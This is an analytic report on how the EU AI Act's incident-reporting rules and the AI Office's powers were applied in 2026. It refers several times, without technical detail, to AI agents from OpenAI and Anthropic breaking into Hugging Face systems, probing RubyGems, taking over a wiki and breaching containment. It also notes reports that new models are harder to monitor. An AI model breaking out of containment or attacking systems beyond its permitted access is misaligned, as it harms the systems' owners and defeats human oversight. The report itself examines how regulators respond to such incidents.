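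*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 19 October 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act offers a basis for this distinction because its exemption for testing ends once a model is on sale. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance noted that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale in Europe and carries reporting duties. If it was already on sale when the test began, the exemption no longer covered it. This would hold even though the unreleased model played a larger part in the attack, because the Code's deadlines apply even when a model is only indirectly involved.

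If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting. On this reading, the duty to report depends on whether a company happens to include a released model in a test, which has little to do with how dangerous the incident is. The conclusion that the Hugging Face incident was reportable is also open to challenge because the Act's own list of harms does not include break-ins. The models did compromise part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but it is debatable whether that amounts to serious harm to property.

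### Who decides what qualifies

To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins even though they could have argued that the law did not require it. But they also decided which incidents to report. On 11 September outside researchers described another case, in which OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

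The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, it probably had nothing to report. Euractiv suggested that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the only incident it clearly reported, the Hugging Face incident, appears to be the most serious.

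Of these four cases, only Anthropic's was first disclosed by the company responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems, and outside researchers exposed the activity on the wiki and RubyGems. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced its promised framework and disclosed further cases of misalignment. The framework may make events like the wiki takeover public sooner, but it is an internal policy that OpenAI can change.

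In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. Their open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies claim. If a company does not report an incident, for example, the AI Office has to learn of it from users, victims, researchers or the press. Even in the cases it knew about, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent formal questions, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Euronews's reporting.

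## The AI Office: from dialogue to formal requests

The AI Office supervised the most advanced models for a year before it could compel their providers to act. It spent that year in private talks with companies and sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In early December it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about the summer's incidents.

### The grace year

During the grace year, providers already had to notify the Commission of new models with systemic risk, and signatories had to send it their Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. But the Commission could not yet investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines (Soares, 2026).

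The AI Office relied instead on technical compliance dialogues, informal talks in which it reviewed how a provider handled systemic risk and asked for improvements. On its help site for the Act, the European Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and answering providers' questions. The talks are private, so outsiders cannot tell what any company changed because of them. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, saw some of this supervision from the companies' side and describes it as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

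In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission said it would treat a signatory that had not implemented every commitment straight away as acting in good faith, and would help it reach full compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines also promise signatories more trust, while companies that did not sign can expect more requests and must give more detailed answers. These promises gave companies a reason to sign, but they also make it harder to say when a signatory that falls short has broken the Code.

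Dialogue worked less well when the AI Office wanted access to a model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in May that Commission officials were about to visit San Francisco to learn more about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and to ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU. Two months later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to access some advanced models, including Mythos. The Commission has promised a plan for structured access.

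The Hugging Face break-in happened in the last weeks of the grace year. On 31 July the Commission was in talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI seems to have told the Commission before it told the public, so the complaint points to a different weakness of private dialogue, which is that the regulator may know of an incident while the parliament that oversees it does not.

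### The dispute over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that by mid-September critics were questioning whether the model met the Act's requirements. Their main concern appears to have been the public summary of training content required by Article 53, which GPT-5 needed immediately because it was a new model. That duty applies to every GPAI provider and is not one of Working Group 4's commitments.

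The Commission could raise the matter with OpenAI but could not compel an answer or impose a penalty. It took its first enforcement measure in August 2026 but has announced no finding against OpenAI since, so the dispute has had no public resolution.

The problem was not limited to OpenAI. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only vague information about their training data, or none. Some of the first formal requests went to developers that had not published the required form. The Commission did not name them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was among them. By the time of these requests, OpenAI had replaced the model with GPT-5.6, which shows that a company could release a model, face questions about it and replace it before the Commission could demand documents.

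### The powers since August 2026

The Commission's new powers become more severe step by step.

| Step | Article of the Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code |
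| Required mitigation | 93 | Require a provider to meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk |
| Restriction or withdrawal | 93 | Require a provider to limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it |
| Fine | 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel alerts it to a systemic risk. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. Its list of members includes Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Working Group 4.

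The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it demands access or corrective measures. Unlike the informal talks, this dialogue can create legal obligations. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. The Commission could use the procedure to bind a particular company to parts of the voluntary Code, such as appointing a risk officer who does not also run research.

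A fine can come before the final step. The 3% ceiling also covers failures to comply with requests for information or evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that figure seems to come from Article 99, which sets penalties for other parts of the Act.

For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4%, and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows up to 6%. However, the Commission imposes fines on model providers itself, while data protection cases depend on national authorities, some of which have too few staff.

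### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said that not every provider had received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The requests therefore do not necessarily show which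 companies the AI Office suspected or was satisfied with.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. Virkkunen later added that this included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.
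- **External evaluation:** how much access companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring of use:** how companies track what people do with a model after its release.

Signatories that used no outside evaluator must give their reasons in their Model Reports, and their answers on external evaluation could show whether those reasons were good. Virkkunen's description does not mention Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. The AI Office may have asked about it among the additional Article 55 questions, but there is no public sign that it did.

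The copyright questions show more clearly how dialogue leads to a formal request. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had approached developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal enquiries. A company that ignores the formal request can expect a second, then a fine if it still does not answer.

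### The questions about the summer's incidents

Informal contact continued alongside the requests. In early September, after the news about the German wiki, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the Commission remained in "very close contact" with OpenAI, according to an AFP report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding their voluntary documents insufficient.

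According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, the AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The first question matters most for Commitment 9, because until then the companies had largely decided which incidents to bring to the AI Office. If either company leaves out a case that later becomes public, the Commission could pursue that company for an incomplete answer without first proving that the incident was reportable.

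It is unclear whether the AI Office questioned the companies about these incidents once or twice. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. In a November article summarised by Uuk, the news outlet Rapporteur wrote that the Commission had requested "additional" information. The request included a question about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

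Two rounds seem more likely. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October, the day of the dpa-AFX report, and discussed the incidents and the difficulty of monitoring models. The Commission says the panel has contributed questions to the requests since that meeting. This fits a first demand by 9 October and a second, with the panel's questions, before late November. But "additional" might only mean in addition to the August requests, and the Commission has not given separate dates.

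No formal proceeding, finding or fine had followed by 6 December. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

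Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would partly avoid the dispute over whether the companies had to report incidents in tests of unreleased models, because the Act's duty to assess risk explicitly mentions development. Lawyers could still object, as they already have, on the basis of the exemption for research and testing. The companies might also argue that, because the break-ins happened before 2 August, the Commission can penalise only failures that continued after its powers began.

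### What the chairs had asked for

When the chairs and vice-chairs published the Safety and Security chapter in July 2025, they also asked the Commission for changes that would help the chapter work. The Commission has clearly met one of the five requests in the table.

| Request in July 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A mechanism for updating the Code | No revised Code, though the Commission has added an incident template and a study of Commitment 8 |
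| A narrower scope | The threshold of 10^25 operations remains |
| A whistleblower channel | Open since late 2025 |
| 100 staff in the AI safety unit | 36 to about 40 people |
| A foresight unit | No such unit in the Commission's announcement on enforcement |

Uuk reported the launch of the whistleblower tool on 1 December 2025. People who work with a provider can use it to report possible violations securely, and the AI Office keeps the information confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build on a provider's model have a separate channel. These tools let the AI Office learn of incidents that a provider does not report, but they do not replace the promise not to retaliate against employees, which the final Code reduced to an example.

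The Commission does some of the work of a foresight unit in other ways. In November, the AI Office presented a review of technological developments to the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society. The review covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. The Scientific Panel discussed self-improving AI systems at its October meeting.

Staffing is the largest shortfall. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, and other press reports up to September put the number at no more than about 40. The chairs had asked for 100. A report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has given the AI Office more to do, including supervising AI systems whose provider also made the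 underlying model.

The AI Office can get outside help from its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and from the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. It has also published a report on the requirements for external evaluators and asked experts for input on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. But most panel members have jobs in universities, and Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess these models. Outside experts can help write questions and run tests, but the AI Office still needs its own staff to read the answers and build a legal case.

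### How hard to enforce

The European Commission prefers to talk first. Before August, it wrote that the dialogues would continue and, if anything, intensify, and that it would use formal powers where dialogue was not enough. This approach makes sense because the Code leaves much of the method to each company, so many questions about compliance concern technical judgement more than clear violations. Talks also take less time than legal proceedings, which matters to a small unit, and companies may volunteer more information when they do not fear a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, told the Commission about their break-ins while it still had no power to fine them.

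The evidence from autumn is less favourable. Both companies' voluntary documents were inadequate, even though the incidents were serious and already public. The AI Office then sent formal requests, as it had said it would, but the first reports that it had questioned the two companies about these incidents came about two months after it gained the power to send such requests.

In a November open letter, The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament also signed. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026 as models gained dangerous hacking abilities and attacked European IT systems. They also want the EU to be able to check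 providers' claims about the computing power they use and their evaluation results.

The case for checking claims is stronger than the case for immediate penalties. The Commission is still reading the replies, and a fine that a court later overturned because of the research exemption would weaken its position in future cases. To check claims, the AI Office needs only grounds for an evaluation, such as insufficient information, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The two companies' first set of documents was insufficient by its own account. A model evaluation would also produce evidence that does not come from the provider.

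In May 2026 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission with four members from other parts of the Parliament, including Benifei. They said that the AI Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks, as The Next Web reported. An understaffed office would struggle to check what companies tell it in a dialogue, and would struggle even more to evaluate several models while defending its decisions in court.

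Providers have made few public objections to the requests themselves. Meta argued in 2025 that the Code went beyond the Act, and lawyers now make a similar argument about questions on internal testing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately replied to Bloomberg about the possible investigations.

The Digital Services Act offers a rough comparison. Its duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. Christoph points out that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions and publishing preliminary findings. If the Commission opened cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it would be moving at a similar pace. The 2026 requests may already have had some of the same effect, but the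 companies' answers are confidential, and neither the AI Office nor the companies have said publicly what changed.
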